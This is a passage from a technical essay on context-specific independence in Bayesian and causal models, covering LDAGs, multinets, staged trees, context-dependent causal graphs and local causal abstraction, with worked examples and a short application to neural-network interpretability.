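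In such a tree, a parent's arrow is vacuous in a given context if the parent appears on no branch compatible with that context. The back heater doesn't appear on the shut-door branches, so its arrow to T is vacuous when C = 0. Checking this takes time proportional to the size of the tree.

But the flat has another context-specific independence that this tree doesn't show. When the back heater is off, the door makes no difference to the front room, because the term 4·C·H₂ is zero whether C is 0 or 1. The reading rule can't identify this independence because the tree tests the door on every branch. A tree that tests the back heater first shows it, but no longer shows that the back heater is irrelevant when the door is shut. No tree can show both, because one of the two tests has to come before the other.

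When the front heater is off, three of the four combinations of door and back heater give 12 degrees, and only an open door with the back heater on gives 16. No single branch covers exactly those three combinations, so the tree must end in 12 degrees at least twice. Pensar and colleagues identify this duplication as a general weakness of trees, and it is one of their reasons for labelling the arrows instead.

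### A guard at the door

An example from Dan Geiger and David Heckerman's *Advances in Probabilistic Reasoning* (1991) shows how the notations differ. (Dan Geiger is not Atticus Geiger, who works on causal abstraction.) A guard has to tell whether a person approaching a building is a worker, an approved visitor or a spy. The guard can see the person's gender and whether they wear a badge. Spies are mostly men and always wear badges, visitors never wear them, and among workers, women tend to wear them more often than men.

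Let h be the type of person, g the gender and b the badge. An ordinary Bayesian network has arrows from h to g, from h to b, and from g to b. The three types of person need two probabilities, since the third follows from the other two. Gender needs three, one for each type, and the badge needs six, one for each combination of type and gender, for a total of 11. The arrow from g to b is needed only for the workers, but this can't be seen from the graph.

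A Bayesian multinet uses two graphs. The graph for workers has an arrow from g to b and needs three probabilities, one for gender and one for the badge at each gender. The graph for spies and visitors has arrows from h to g and from h to b but none between g and b. It needs five probabilities, one to divide spies from visitors, two for gender and two for the badge. One more probability gives how often the person is a worker, so the total is 9.

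A labelled directed acyclic graph (LDAG) keeps the single graph but adds the label {spy, visitor} to the arrow from g to b, which means the arrow is absent for those two types. The badge then needs two probabilities for workers but only one each for spies and visitors.

| Probabilities to specify | Ordinary graph | Multinet | LDAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of person | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Gender | 3 | 3 | 3 |
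| Badge | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| Total | 11 | 9 | 9 |

If we take the story literally, only seven of the nine need estimating, because the badge probability is 1 for spies and 0 for visitors. The example is also slightly odd in that badge and gender are independent among spies only because a spy's badge never varies.

### What a label contains

Pensar and colleagues formally define the label on an arrow from X to Y as the set of assignments to Y's other parents under which X and Y are independent. The arrow can therefore have a label only if Y has at least two parents.

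In the flat, the label on the arrow from the back heater to T lists states of T's other parents, the front heater and the door, in that order. The label is {(0, 0), (1, 0)}, or (∗, 0) for short, where the star stands for any value. The arrow from the door to T has the same label, with the back heater's state in second place. The LDAG records both independences, which no tree could show together. It needs four distributions for T, while the best tree needs six endpoints.

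To draw the graph for a context, we remove an arrow if its label contains every assignment compatible with that context. The context C = 0 is compatible with (0, 0) and (1, 0), which are both in the back heater's label, so we remove that arrow. If we know only that the front heater is on, the compatible assignments are (1, 0) and (1, 1). We keep the arrow in this case because (1, 1) is not in the label.

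Each label concerns a change in one parent while the others stay fixed. When the door is shut and the back heater is off, both arrows disappear, because neither opening the door alone nor switching on the heater alone changes the front room's temperature. Doing both, however, warms the room by four degrees.

Different sets of labels can imply the same independences. Suppose a variable has parents P, Q and R, and consider only the cases where R = 1. The label on Q's arrow lists both values of P, so Q never matters in these cases. The label on P's arrow lists Q = 0, so P doesn't matter when Q = 0. Since Q never matters, P can't matter when Q = 1 either, and the variable has the same distribution for all four combinations of P and Q. An LDAG is maximal if its labels already include every such consequence. Pensar and colleagues prove that two maximal LDAGs with the same arrows represent the same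 independences only if their labels are identical.

A maximal LDAG is regular if no label contains every possible assignment. An arrow with a label that does would vanish in all contexts, so we should delete it. A label may become full in this way only after we add the missing assignments that the existing labels imply. We can consider only maximal, regular LDAGs without losing generality, because every LDAG is equivalent to one.

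Labels cannot record every regularity in a table. With the door open, one heater gives 16 degrees whichever heater it is. The count of heaters, N, depends on this equality, but the equality is not a context-specific independence, because each heater still affects the temperature. The labels in an LDAG show that the back heater has no effect when the door is shut, but not that the heaters are interchangeable when it is open. Labels alone are not enough here to support the idea that a change of structure marks where a human concept applies.

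### Contexts made of several values

The guard's second graph covers two types of person. In general, a multinet has a distinguished variable whose values are the competing hypotheses. The modeler divides these values into groups and draws a separate Bayesian network for each group, assuming that the true hypothesis is in that group.

This allows a kind of independence that LDAG labels cannot record. Dan Geiger and Heckerman add executives to the story, who arrive in limousines but otherwise look like workers. Gender and badge then help the guard to tell a spy from a visitor, but not a worker from an executive. In the graph for workers and executives, neither g nor b has an arrow from h. The paper calls this subset independence, since it holds when h comes from a subset of its values. A label on the arrow from h to b could only list genders for which the type of person makes no difference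 at all, and there are none. (What defines this situation is a set of possible values of h, and not a single assignment such as h = worker.)

The same paper shows that fixing a context can create dependences as well as remove them. Suppose two independent reports, one economic and one military, each make spying more likely, so both have arrows into h. If the guard learns that the person is a spy, then learning that the economic report was alarming makes the military one less necessary as an explanation. The reports are now dependent, because h is a collider between them. The graph for spies and visitors would need a link between the reports that the full graph doesn't have.

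The authors suggest first using the reports to revise the probabilities of spy, visitor and worker, then using the multinet for what the guard sees. This works when the reports give information about gender, badges and limousines only through the type of person. The difficulty doesn't arise if the distinguished variable has no causes in the model.

### Similarity networks

Every graph in a multinet contains every variable, so someone has to specify how gender relates to badges even when neither helps separate the hypotheses. Heckerman ran into this problem while building Pathfinder, a system for diagnosing diseases of the lymph nodes. The expert pathologist, when asked whether one feature would change their belief about another, sometimes replied, "I've never thought about these two features at the same time before."

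Similarity networks let the expert leave such questions out. Each local graph compares a few similar hypotheses and contains only the variables that help distinguish them. The groups must now overlap, so that a chain of comparisons connects all the hypotheses. For the guard, the groups could be {spy, visitor}, {visitor, worker} and {worker, executive}, with limousines appearing only in the last group's graph.

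Geiger and Heckerman's *Inference Algorithms for Similarity Networks* (1993) explains how to combine the comparisons. Suppose that, given what the guard has seen, a spy is four times as likely as a visitor, a worker twice as likely as a visitor, and a worker three times as likely as an executive. The ratio of spy to visitor to worker to executive is then 12 : 3 : 6 : 2. Dividing by the total of 23 gives probabilities of about 0.52, 0.13, 0.26 and 0.09.

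The method assumes that no combination of values has probability zero, but the guard's story violates this. A person wearing a badge cannot be a visitor, so a comparison with visitors can no longer connect spies to workers. The paper gives a slower algorithm for such cases.

*Probabilistic Similarity Networks* (Heckerman, 1991) describes how similarity networks helped in building Pathfinder, which covered more than 60 diseases and 100 findings. Heckerman and the expert failed to build an ordinary network for it directly, but succeeded in about 40 hours by using a similarity network. They also grouped diseases that gave a finding the same probability, which cut the number of probabilities the expert had to supply from 75,000 to 14,000.

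In Pathfinder, people chose the contexts before the system did any calculation, using an expert's judgement about which diseases resemble each other. A different choice would also have been valid but might have revealed fewer independences.

### Staged trees

A staged tree lays out all the variables in sequence, with a branch for each value. In the guard example, the tree branches first on type, then gender, then badge. Each point in the tree stands for a partial history, such as "worker, female". Points where the next variable has the same distribution form a stage, and authors usually give them the same colour. *Bayesian Causal Effect Estimation for Categorical Data using Staged Tree Models* (2025) describes the colouring as playing the role that missing arrows play in an ordinary graph.

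The guard's tree has six points just before the badge. Male and female spies form one stage, male and female visitors form another, and male and female workers are each in a stage of their own. The four stages need four probabilities, type needs two and gender needs three, so the total is again 9.

Stages can also record equalities that are not context-specific independences. In the flat, the tree can put "door open, front heater on, back heater off" in the same stage as "door open, front heater off, back heater on". All the histories that lead to 16 degrees can share one stage, so T needs only three distributions, for 12, 16 and 20 degrees, whereas the LDAG needed four.

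However, the stages may follow no pattern a reader can put into words, and the tree grows quickly with the number of variables. A chain event graph is a more compact equivalent, which *Learning Staged Trees from Incomplete Data* (2024) describes as the result of merging together points of the tree. But Duarte and Solus (2021), in *Representation of Context-Specific Causal Models with Observational and Interventional Data*, argue that it can still be hard to see from a chain event graph which variable directly affects which, even with very few variables.

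Their alternative is the context-specific staged tree, or CStree, in which a stage must consist of all the histories that share particular values of particular variables. "All spies" qualifies, since it fixes h and leaves gender open. The two histories with one heater on don't qualify, because the only value they share is an open door, and the histories with no heaters on and with both on share that too. Because of this restriction, a CStree has an equivalent set of ordinary graphs, one for each relevant context, much as a multinet does. Its contexts can involve any earlier variables, whereas a multinet's contexts depend on the distinguished variable.

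A CStree shares one limitation with tree-shaped tables. With the front heater off, the three combinations of door and back heater that give 12 degrees do not form a set with shared values, so they can't all belong to one stage. Describing T would again take six stages.

### Reversed arrows and missing variables

All these notations can show an influence that vanishes, but not all can show one that changes direction. In an electric car, current from the battery turns the wheels during acceleration, and the turning wheels generate current during regenerative braking. Drawing both influences in one graph creates a cycle, which an LDAG does not allow. A CStree can't reverse an arrow between contexts either, because it has a single order for its variables. A multinet can have one graph for accelerating and another for braking, because its definition doesn't require them to share an order.

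*Context-Specific Causal Graph Discovery with Unobserved Contexts* (2025) notes the same limit when it combines graphs from several contexts into one labelled graph, which it describes as possible at least in the "(suitably) acyclic case". The direction of an arrow matters when arrows stand for causes, but it may not matter when the network represents only probabilities. For example, a network with an arrow from current to speed can represent the same joint distribution as one with the arrow reversed.

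Variables that exist only in some contexts are harder to accommodate. For example, a fixed-wing aeroplane has no rotor, so there is no rotor length to measure. By contrast, a similarity network leaves limousines out of the comparison between spies and visitors, but the variable still has a value for each spy, who either arrives in a limousine or doesn't.

Milch, Marthi and colleagues (2005) developed contingent Bayesian networks in *Approximate Inference for Infinite Contingent Bayesian Networks* for problems such as tracking an unknown number of aircraft by radar. A label on each arrow gives the condition under which it is active, whereas a label in an LDAG gives the conditions under which the arrow vanishes. The graph may contain cycles and infinitely many variables. Such a graph can easily fail to define a joint distribution, so the paper also gives general conditions under which it defines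 exactly one.

*Gibbs Sampling in Open-Universe Stochastic Languages* (Arora, de Salvo Braz and colleagues, 2012) is the source of the rotor example. A radar detects an aircraft, which may be a helicopter or a fixed-wing plane, and the signal may contain a pattern called a blade flash. The probability of a flash depends on rotor length for a helicopter but is a fixed number for a plane. A description of the world can therefore stop at "fixed-wing plane, blade flash" and still have a definite probability, which is the probability of a plane times the probability of a flash given a plane. The description "helicopter, blade flash" is incomplete until we add a rotor length.

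Giving planes a rotor length of "null" and treating this as one more value can cause problems in Gibbs sampling, as Arora and colleagues show. Gibbs sampling estimates probabilities by repeatedly changing one variable at a time. Suppose the current guess is a plane with a null rotor length. To switch to a helicopter, the sampler would have to change the type of aircraft while keeping the rotor length null. A helicopter with a null rotor length has probability zero, so the sampler never makes the change, however strongly the evidence favours a helicopter. Arora and colleagues solve this by removing the variables that depend on the type of aircraft and then generating whichever ones the new type needs.

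General staged trees can also leave variables out, because the set of possible later events may depend on earlier ones (*Staged trees for discrete longitudinal data*, 2024). A tree for the aircraft would branch on rotor length only after "helicopter". Poole and Zhang give another example, a bank that asks loan applicants about the value of their house only if they own one.

| Notation | Vanishing arrows | Reversed arrows | Variables that don't exist in some contexts |
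|---|---|---|---|
| Tree-shaped table | Yes, but the order of tests can hide them | No | No |
| LDAG | Yes | No | No |
| Multinet | Yes, for groups of hypotheses | Yes | No |
| Similarity network | Yes, for groups of hypotheses | Yes | No, though it omits unhelpful ones |
| CStree | Yes | No | No |
| General staged tree | Yes | Not if all branches use the same order | Yes |
| Contingent network | Yes | Yes | Yes |

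Newtonian mass and the liquid–gas distinction would belong in different rows of this table. Above the critical temperature, a variable with the values "liquid" and "gas" should be absent, just as a plane has no rotor length variable. An LDAG could show that the liquid–gas variable has no influence there, but would still have to assign it a value.

### The cost of the extra detail

*First-Order Context-Specific Likelihood Weighting in Hybrid Probabilistic Logic Programs* (2022) notes that a computer can check any conditional independence in an ordinary graph in time proportional to the size of the graph. Labels make the corresponding problem much harder. *A logical approach to context-specific independence* (Corander et al., 2019) proves that finding all the independences an LDAG implies is coNP-hard, so no algorithm can solve every case in polynomial time unless P = NP.

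The three rooms with the sliding panel suggest why. A path may look open in the full graph but be closed in every context, and we may have to check the contexts one by one to find this out. If we can set each of 20 two-valued variables to 0 or 1, or leave it open, there are 3²⁰ contexts, or about 3.5 billion.

Tikka and colleagues needed such checks for a program that works out causal effects from observational data, and they found that CSI-separation misses many important independences in practice. Their program therefore also splits the problem into cases and recombines the answers, as we did with the panel. To save time, it treats contexts that leave the same graph as one. For instance, the door and the two heaters have eight joint settings but leave only four different graphs. For an ordinary graph, a polynomial algorithm can decide whether the data determine a given causal effect, but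 Tikka and colleagues prove that once the graph has labels, deciding that the data don't determine the effect is NP-hard.

These results describe the worst case, but context-specific independence can also make calculations faster. The local test for a vacuous arrow still takes little computation, and each arrow it removes simplifies later calculations. Poole and Zhang use this in an algorithm that multiplies only the tables relevant to each context. In their running example, a variable with four parents needs 16 rows in a full table but has only six distinct probabilities.

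Someone who has data but no expert must also learn the structure. For staged trees, *Robust learning of staged tree models* (2024) divides the work into choosing an order for the variables, grouping the points into stages, and estimating the probabilities. The number of possible groupings grows quickly with the number of points. The six points before the badge in the guard's tree can be grouped into stages in 203 ways. If the guard notes one more yes-or-no clue before looking for a badge, there are 12 points and 4,213,597 ways to group them.

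Researchers respond by searching a smaller space or searching less thoroughly. One restricted family is CStrees, and another limits how many variables can directly influence each variable. Duarte and Solus tested CStrees on simulated and real data and found no significant loss of predictive accuracy compared with general staged trees. *Estimating Staged Event Tree Models via Hierarchical Clustering on the Simplex* (2026) instead forms stages by clustering the distributions at different points of the tree.

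For LDAGs, Pensar and colleagues combine a random search over structures with a greedy search that repeatedly makes the change that improves the score most. Their score includes a penalty for complicated labels to prevent overfitting. In a small sample, two probabilities can look equal by chance, and a search through enough possible labels will find some such coincidences.

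## Does an independence seen in data show that the mechanism changed?

A larger sample makes chance coincidences rarer, but a context-specific independence can mislead even when the data are unlimited. Rabel, Günther and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Modeling in Multi-Context Systems*, give an example in which the season affects the temperature, and the temperature affects some outcome only above freezing. Let the outcome be the flow of a mountain stream fed by a spring and by melting snow:

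flow = 3 + 2·max(temperature, 0) + noise

Suppose every winter day stays below freezing. The middle term is then zero all winter, so the flow is independent of the temperature in the context "winter". Snow still melts by the same rule all year. The data contain no warm January days, but one would raise the stream as much as an equally warm day in July.

In the flat with two heaters, the door itself appears in the equation for the front room's temperature, T, and shutting it removes the back heater's term. The data in both examples show a dependence in one context and an independence in the other, but the two examples support different predictions. The prediction that temperature cannot affect the stream in winter will fail in a mild January, whereas the back heater cannot warm the front room while the door is shut, however often people use it.

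The stream is misleading because its support, the set of states that occur with positive probability, contains no state that is both "winter" and "above freezing". Tikka and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming positivity, which means that every combination of values has some chance of occurring. Under positivity, and with no unrecorded common causes, an independence between a variable and one parent, given its other parents, shows that the equation does not depend on that parent in that context. Without positivity, it shows only that the equation does not depend on the parent over the values that occurred.

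An LDAG cannot record the winter independence, because a label on the arrow from temperature to flow can list only values of flow's other parents, and here flow has no other parents.

### Four graphs for one system

Rabel and colleagues separate the two cases by defining several graphs for the same system. Each graph has an arrow from X to Y if changing X alone, within a given set of states, changes the output of Y's equation. For a context where variable R has the value r, the graphs differ in the set of states used and in whether R is fixed at r in the equations.

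| Graph | R in the equations | States that count | Temperature → flow, in winter | Back heater → T, door shut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Union | Free | All that occur in the data | Yes | Yes |
| Descriptive | Fixed at r | Those that occur when R = r | No | No |
| Physical | Fixed at r | All that occur in the data | Yes | No |
| Counterfactual | Fixed at r | Those that would occur if someone forced R to be r | No | No |

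(Since R cannot vary within a context, the descriptive and physical graphs take any arrows that touch R from the union graph.)

The descriptive graph is enough to describe winter on its own, and winter data alone give no reason to predict the flow from the temperature. The physical graph also includes what we learn about the equation from the other seasons, so it keeps the arrow from temperature to flow.

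Every arrow in the descriptive graph is also in the physical graph, because the states that occur in one context are among those that occur overall. Rabel and colleagues also state that every arrow in the physical graph is in the union graph. The counterfactual graph, however, can contain arrows that the union graph lacks. Their example has the structure of a safety interlock, such as a door to an X-ray room that opens only when the machine is off. A meter in the corridor picks up radiation if the door is open and the machine is on. In the data, the reading never depends on the machine's power, because the power is always zero when the door is open. The union graph therefore has no arrow from the machine to the meter. If someone forces the door open while the machine is running, the dependence appears.

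The interlock also shows that their second inclusion needs an extra condition. By definition, the physical graph for "door open" fixes the door as open in the meter's equation but counts every power setting in the data, including those that occur only when the door is shut. Across all these settings, the reading depends on the power, so the physical graph has an arrow that the union graph lacks. The inclusion holds if every combination of the other parents' values that occurs at all also occurs in the context.

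Suppose we add an alarm that sounds when the meter reads above 5. The data contain no reading that high, so neither the union graph nor the physical graph has an arrow from the meter to the alarm. Only the counterfactual graph has one, because forcing the door open produces readings that nobody has seen before.

### What observation can settle

Fixing R changes only the equations that contain R, so a physical change can occur only at a child of R. Rabel and colleagues use this lemma to diagnose changes from data alone.

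Suppose we also record the hours of sunlight, and that season affects sunlight, sunlight affects temperature, and temperature affects the stream's flow. Independence tests on all the data show that season has no direct link to either temperature or flow once we know the sunlight. In winter, the link between temperature and flow disappears. Whichever of the two causes the other, season is not in the equation for the effect, so it did not change that mechanism. The explanation for the unusual winter data must lie earlier in the causal chain, with whatever keeps the temperature low. We can conclude this without knowing the equation.

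Showing that a mechanism did change is harder. One sufficient condition is that R is a parent of Y and shares no ancestors with Y's other parents. Those parents then have the same distribution in every context, so a lack of variation can't explain a missing arrow. The door in the flat meets this condition, since nothing in the model affects both the door and the heaters. The condition would fail if people shut the door only when the back heater was off.

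Data from other contexts can sometimes help answer this question. Rabel and colleagues describe a solar-powered weather station whose power supply normally depends on the direction its panels are set to face. One day the dependence disappears, and an engineer finds and repairs a broken pointing mechanism. Later it disappears again, this time at night. To separate the two cases, we can learn the usual relationship from normal data and ask whether an independence test would have detected it under the conditions in which it disappeared. By day the test would have detected the dependence, so its absence is evidence of a fault. At night there is almost no light to collect, so the test would have found no dependence even with working panels.

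The same check matters when the cause varies only a little within a context. Suppose an outcome rises by one unit for each degree of temperature, with noise that has a standard deviation of 5. If temperature has a standard deviation of 10 degrees over the year, its correlation with the outcome is about 0.89. In a month when temperature has a standard deviation of 1 degree, the correlation is about 0.20, and a standard test on 50 observations would usually miss it.

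Observation can recover most of the descriptive graph if, as is usually assumed, there are no hidden common causes and no independences that arise from exact cancellations. It can also recover parts of the physical graph, though Rabel and colleagues leave open whether it can recover the rest. Recovering the counterfactual graph generally requires experiments if R has causes within the system, as the interlocked door does. If it has none, as with the seasons, forcing a context produces the same states as waiting for it.

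### Contexts that are effects of the system

Many contexts have causes within the system. *Causal discovery with endogenous context variables* (Günther, Popescu et al., 2024) uses soil moisture as its main example. Rain makes soil wetter, and evaporation makes it drier. When the soil is dry, there is an additional feedback between the soil and evaporation. A researcher studying this feedback would naturally select days when the soil is dry, but this selection can create a dependence between rain and evaporation that is not causal.

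A simplified version shows why. Suppose rain and strong evaporation each occur on half the days, independently, and the soil is dry except when it rains and evaporation is weak. Then it rains on half of the dry days with strong evaporation and on none of the dry days with weak evaporation. Soil moisture is a collider between rain and evaporation, as the front room's temperature was between the heaters.

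Using all the data avoids this selection bias but yields one graph for all contexts, which does not show when the feedback is present. Günther and colleagues combine the two approaches by modifying the PC algorithm, a standard method that starts with a link between every pair of variables and deletes a link when it finds a set of other variables that makes the pair independent. Their version uses data from a single context when that set includes R, and all the data otherwise. This works because an arrow can physically vanish only if it points to a child of R, and for such an arrow the set needs to include R. Selection bias arises between causes of R. Without cycles, a variable cannot be both a cause and a child of R, so the rule always chooses suitable data for the test that matters.

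They tested the method on random systems of eight variables, one of which was the context. It found fewer false links than running the ordinary algorithm on each context separately, but its error rate rose considerably when it also had to discover which variables the context affected. They attribute this mainly to the test they used for mixtures of continuous and categorical variables, and a more flexible test lowered the rate.

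Some missing arrows cannot be detected by any such test. In an example from Rabel and colleagues, slightly simplified here, X consists of a letter, a or b, and a digit, 0 or 1. Y copies the letter. If the letter is a, Y usually copies the digit too, but if it is b, Y gets its digit from a fair coin toss. R records the letter and, with a 10% error rate, whether the two digits agree. When R is "b, agree", the digits agree 90% of the time, although the equation for Y does not use the digit of X when the letter is b. The digits are also dependent in the full data because of the cases with the letter a, so no independence test would delete the arrow from X to Y, whether it used the full data or only one context.

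The choice of context variable matters as well. Günther and colleagues point out that their version of the freezing example lacks a variable that would describe the change properly, namely whether the temperature is above the threshold. If F is 1 above freezing and 0 below, we can write the stream's equation as

flow = 3 + 2·F·temperature + noise

and F now removes the temperature's influence in the same way that the door removes the heater's. The independence comes from missing states if we choose the season as the context and from the equation if we choose F. However, F is only a restatement of the temperature, and nobody can set one without the other.

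They also give conditions under which the descriptive, physical and counterfactual graphs coincide. The simplest condition has two parts: every equation must respond to any change in any of its inputs, unless R explicitly turns that input off, and every variable must keep varying within each context. The stream violates the first part because the flow is flat below freezing. A solar panel at night violates the second because its output stays at zero, so the data can't show anything depending on it.

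All of this assumes that someone has recorded the context. If not, one can sort the data into contexts and then test each one, but *Context-Specific Causal Graph Discovery with Unobserved Contexts* finds that this can work worse on larger data sets, because the independence tests become sensitive enough to detect the errors in the sorting. The paper's alternative is to test directly whether two variables are always dependent, always independent, or dependent only some of the time, and to leave until later the question of when they are dependent.

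### Computing an effect that the plain graph leaves open

Knowing where a mechanism is switched off can help even when no independence is visible. In 1995 Judea Pearl introduced the do-calculus, three rules for rewriting a prediction about an intervention until it contains only quantities that ordinary data provide. Kivva, Novik and Kiyavash (2026), in *On the Incompleteness of do-calculus for Universal Identifiability*, confirm that the rules are complete for a known graph and one set of observational data, which means that if they yield no formula, the graph and the data do not determine the effect. This guarantee no longer holds if we also know some context-specific independences.

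Tikka and colleagues show this with a graph of four variables, which could describe the following medical case. X is 1 if a patient receives an antibiotic, and Y is 1 if the patient recovers. L is the unrecorded severity of the illness. A is 0 if the infection is susceptible to the drug and 1 if it is resistant. L and A each affect both treatment and recovery. The do-calculus cannot identify the effect of the drug from this graph alone, because L is a hidden common cause of X and Y.

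Now suppose we know two more things. For susceptible infections the hospital assigns the drug by tossing a coin, so the arrow from L to X vanishes when A = 0. For resistant infections the drug does nothing, so the arrow from X to Y vanishes when A = 1. When A = 0, we can therefore read the drug's effect directly from the data. When A = 1, we can ignore the drug and use the overall recovery rate:

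P(Y | do(X)) = P(A = 0)·P(Y | X, A = 0) + P(A = 1)·P(Y | A = 1)

To see what this formula achieves, suppose half of the infections are resistant and half of each kind are severe. Without an effective drug, 80% of mild cases and 20% of severe ones recover. For susceptible infections the drug raises these figures to 90% and 70%. Doctors give the drug to 90% of severe resistant cases and 10% of mild ones. These are the recovery rates in the hospital's records:

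| Infection | With the drug | Without the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Susceptible | 80% | 50% |
| Resistant | 26% | 74% |

Overall, 50% of patients with resistant infections recover. The formula gives a recovery rate of 65% if everyone receives the drug and 50% if nobody does, so the drug raises recovery by 15 percentage points. The usual adjustment compares treated and untreated patients within each type of infection and averages the results. That gives 53% with the drug and 62% without it, so the drug wrongly appears to reduce recovery.

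Treatment and recovery are strongly dependent among the resistant infections, even though the drug has no effect on recovery there. They are independent only given the severity, which is missing from the records. This case is the reverse of the frozen stream, where the data show an independence although the mechanism is intact.

Knowledge that an arrow vanishes must therefore come from somewhere else, such as the hospital's protocol or a laboratory test. Mokhtarian, Jamshidi and colleagues (2021) make this point in *Causal Effect Identification with Context-specific Independence Relations of Control Variables* about independences that hold only given an unrecorded variable. They also give a condition under which a researcher can learn from observational data alone that an arrow vanishes. The condition requires that the variables at both ends of the arrow are recorded, and that some set of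 recorded variables separates them once the arrow is gone. The hospital example fails this condition because severity links treatment and recovery.

Mokhtarian and colleagues also find that the calculation is much simpler when the context variables are recorded and have no causes in the graph. An effect is then computable exactly when it is computable in the graph for every context. The type of infection meets this requirement, so we could solve the two contexts separately and average the answers, as the formula does. Their algorithm handles graphs of 100 variables quickly, whereas they report that the earlier search by Tikka and colleagues sometimes takes half an hour on graphs of ten. The shortcut can fail for other kinds of context variable, because an effect may be computable in every context's graph without being computable overall, as Tikka and colleagues prove.

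### Setting a network's internal states

Neural networks badly violate positivity. Their internal values are all functions of the input, so most combinations of those values never occur in normal use, although a researcher can set them directly.

Rabel and colleagues briefly apply their graphs to neural networks. In a dense network, every unit in one layer feeds every unit in the next, so the full causal graph has every possible arrow between neighbouring layers. If the inputs are all pictures of cats, however, many units barely respond to changes in the units that feed them. The descriptive graph omits the arrows into those units, and may be sparse enough to help explain how the network processes pictures of cats.

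Many networks use a function called a ReLU, which returns its input if that is positive and zero otherwise, just like max(temperature, 0) in the equation for the stream. Consider a unit y = max(0, t), and suppose t lies between −3 and −1 for every picture of a cat. Replacing t with its value from another cat picture leaves y at zero, which supports leaving the arrow from t to y out of the descriptive graph for cat pictures. Replacing t with a value of 2 from a picture of a car changes y to 2, which shows that the connection still works.

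The lemma about children of the context variable implies that independences will often appear in data without a change in mechanism. Suppose the context variable is "the picture shows a cat". This is a fact about the input and does not appear in the equation of any unit deep inside the network, so if an arrow vanishes there, it is because of the values that cat pictures produce. An arrow can vanish through a physical change only if the context variable appears in the equation of the unit where the arrow ends.

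An internal unit can play that role. Let y = max(0, h − 10·c), where c is 0 or 1, and suppose that inputs produce every value of h from 0 to 5, and no others, for both values of c. When c = 0, y equals h. When c = 1, y is zero for all of these values, so the arrow from h to y is missing from both the physical graph and the descriptive one. But if an experimenter sets h to 12 while c = 1, y becomes 2.

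Whether this last result matters depends on the purpose of the explanation. If the aim is to explain how the network handles its usual inputs, a value of h that never occurs is irrelevant, like the X-ray room's alarm on an ordinary day. If someone plans to edit the network's activations, or if unusual inputs could push h to 12, leaving out the arrow would lead to a wrong prediction. A claim that one part of a network has no effect on another in some context is therefore incomplete without the range of values over which it holds.

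## When does a context make a map between two models valid?

The number of heaters that are on, N, correctly predicts how the allowed interventions change the front room's temperature when the door of the flat is open, but not when it is shut. We would like to call N a valid abstraction in the open-door context only, and the published definitions come close to allowing this. They let a modeller restrict the interventions, and some of them let a map leave states without a value. But they don't specify how to derive those restrictions from a context, or when the restricted claim is still informative. The local definition, the three conditions below, the switch example and the link to context-specific independence are new here. The commuting equation and every result with a named source come from the literature.

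### The commuting equation in one context

Take the low-level model L and hold the context variable C at the value c. Call the result L_c. In the flat, holding the door open turns the equation T = 12 + 4·H₁ + 4·C·H₂ into T = 12 + 4·H₁ + 4·H₂. Now choose an alignment for this context alone, with its own value maps, and let τ_c and ω_c be the maps for states and interventions that it yields. The high-level model H is a locally valid abstraction of L in the context c if

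τ_c(L_c[i]) = H[ω_c(i)]

for every allowed intervention i that leaves C at c and that ω_c can translate. This is the earlier commuting equation, except that C cannot move and another context may have a different map or none.

H has no subscript because the person's rule stays the same. Someone who explains the temperature by T = 12 + 4N is making a claim about that rule, and we ask whether anything in the low-level model can serve as N while C = c.

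A useful local abstraction has to meet three conditions:

- low-level settings to which the map gives the same value must have the same effects on everything the high-level model keeps;
- the allowed interventions must stay in the context;
- the concept must take at least two values there.

### Same value, same effects

Suppose the map gives two settings of a group, g and g′, the same value x. Then setting the group to g and setting it to g′ both translate into do(X = x). The right side of the equation is the same for both interventions, so the left side must be too. Every effect kept in the high-level model must therefore be the same for g and g′, whatever values we give its other causes.

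The converse holds for interventions that set whole groups at once. If settings with the same value always have the same effects, we can write the high-level equation for each effect by picking any setting with the right value and computing its effect in the low-level model.

*Neural Causal Abstractions* (Xia and Bareinboim, 2024) calls the unrestricted version of this requirement the abstract invariance condition and illustrates it with a simplified version of the cholesterol example, in which HDL and LDL are each either low (0) or high (1). A person gets heart disease if LDL is high and HDL is low, except that chance reverses the outcome in 10% of cases. If LDL is forced high and HDL low, 90% of people get heart disease; if LDL is forced low and HDL high, 10% do. Total cholesterol is 1 in both cases, so no model that contains only the total can predict both figures. The difference, LDL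 − HDL, meets the condition. It is 0 when both are low and when both are high, and 10% of people get heart disease in either case.

Xia and Bareinboim prove that the condition settles whether a suitable high-level model exists. A model that matches every observational, interventional and counterfactual probability exists exactly when the low-level model, or another with the same probabilities, satisfies it. Their algorithm then builds the high-level model by picking representative settings, as above. (*Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations* (2025) extends the theory to maps that break the condition.)

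Suppose the high-level model keeps C as a separate variable, and nothing in the model causes C. Two low-level states can then map to the same high-level state only if they have the same value of C. The abstract invariance condition therefore splits into one requirement for each value of C, all using the same value map. A locally valid abstraction only has to meet the requirement for c, so other contexts can use different maps.

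The choice of effects matters as much as the choice of context. In another of Xia and Bareinboim's examples, a food scientist replaces the carbohydrate, fat and protein in a dish with a single number, its calories. Five grams of carbohydrate and five grams of protein each count as 20 calories. Treating them as equal may be right if body mass index is the only effect in the model, but it is wrong if the model also includes blood sugar, because carbohydrate raises blood sugar much more than protein does. Anyone claiming local validity should therefore name the effects the claim covers.

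### Interventions that leave the context

Suppose the landlord fits a device that shuts the connecting door whenever the back heater comes on. At first the door is open and only the front heater is on, so the front room is at 16 degrees. We then turn the front heater off and the back one on. N stays at 1, but the door shuts and the front room falls to 12 degrees. N is still a valid summary of the flat with its door open, but our intervention shut the door and so took the flat out of that context. To test N in that context, we would have to wedge the door open first, which is what holding C at c does in the definition.

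An interchange intervention in a neural network can also change the context. If the copied activations carry information about the source input's context, they may move the base input into that context. The experimenter can draw both inputs from the same context, but should still check that the intervention doesn't change intermediate values of C.

Restricting the interventions also makes the equation easier to satisfy, as Beckers and Halpern's two unrelated models showed. Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald (2025), in *What is causal about causal models and representations?*, use a different cholesterol model, in which a heart disease score equals 2·LDL − HDL plus noise. In their data LDL and HDL vary independently and by the same amount, so each extra unit of total cholesterol goes with an extra half point on the score. A model that treats this as the causal effect of total cholesterol is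 right about a diet that raises LDL and HDL equally, but wrong about one that raises only LDL, where each extra unit adds two points. They point out that this model would be valid for a small enough set of actions, and that if the only "action" is doing nothing, every model that fits the data is valid.

### A concept that never varies

In the context where both heaters are off, N is always 0 and T is always 12. The rule T = 12 + 4N is therefore true, but it would also be true with any other number in place of the 4. We call a local abstraction vacuously valid if it holds only because the concept never changes value within the context.

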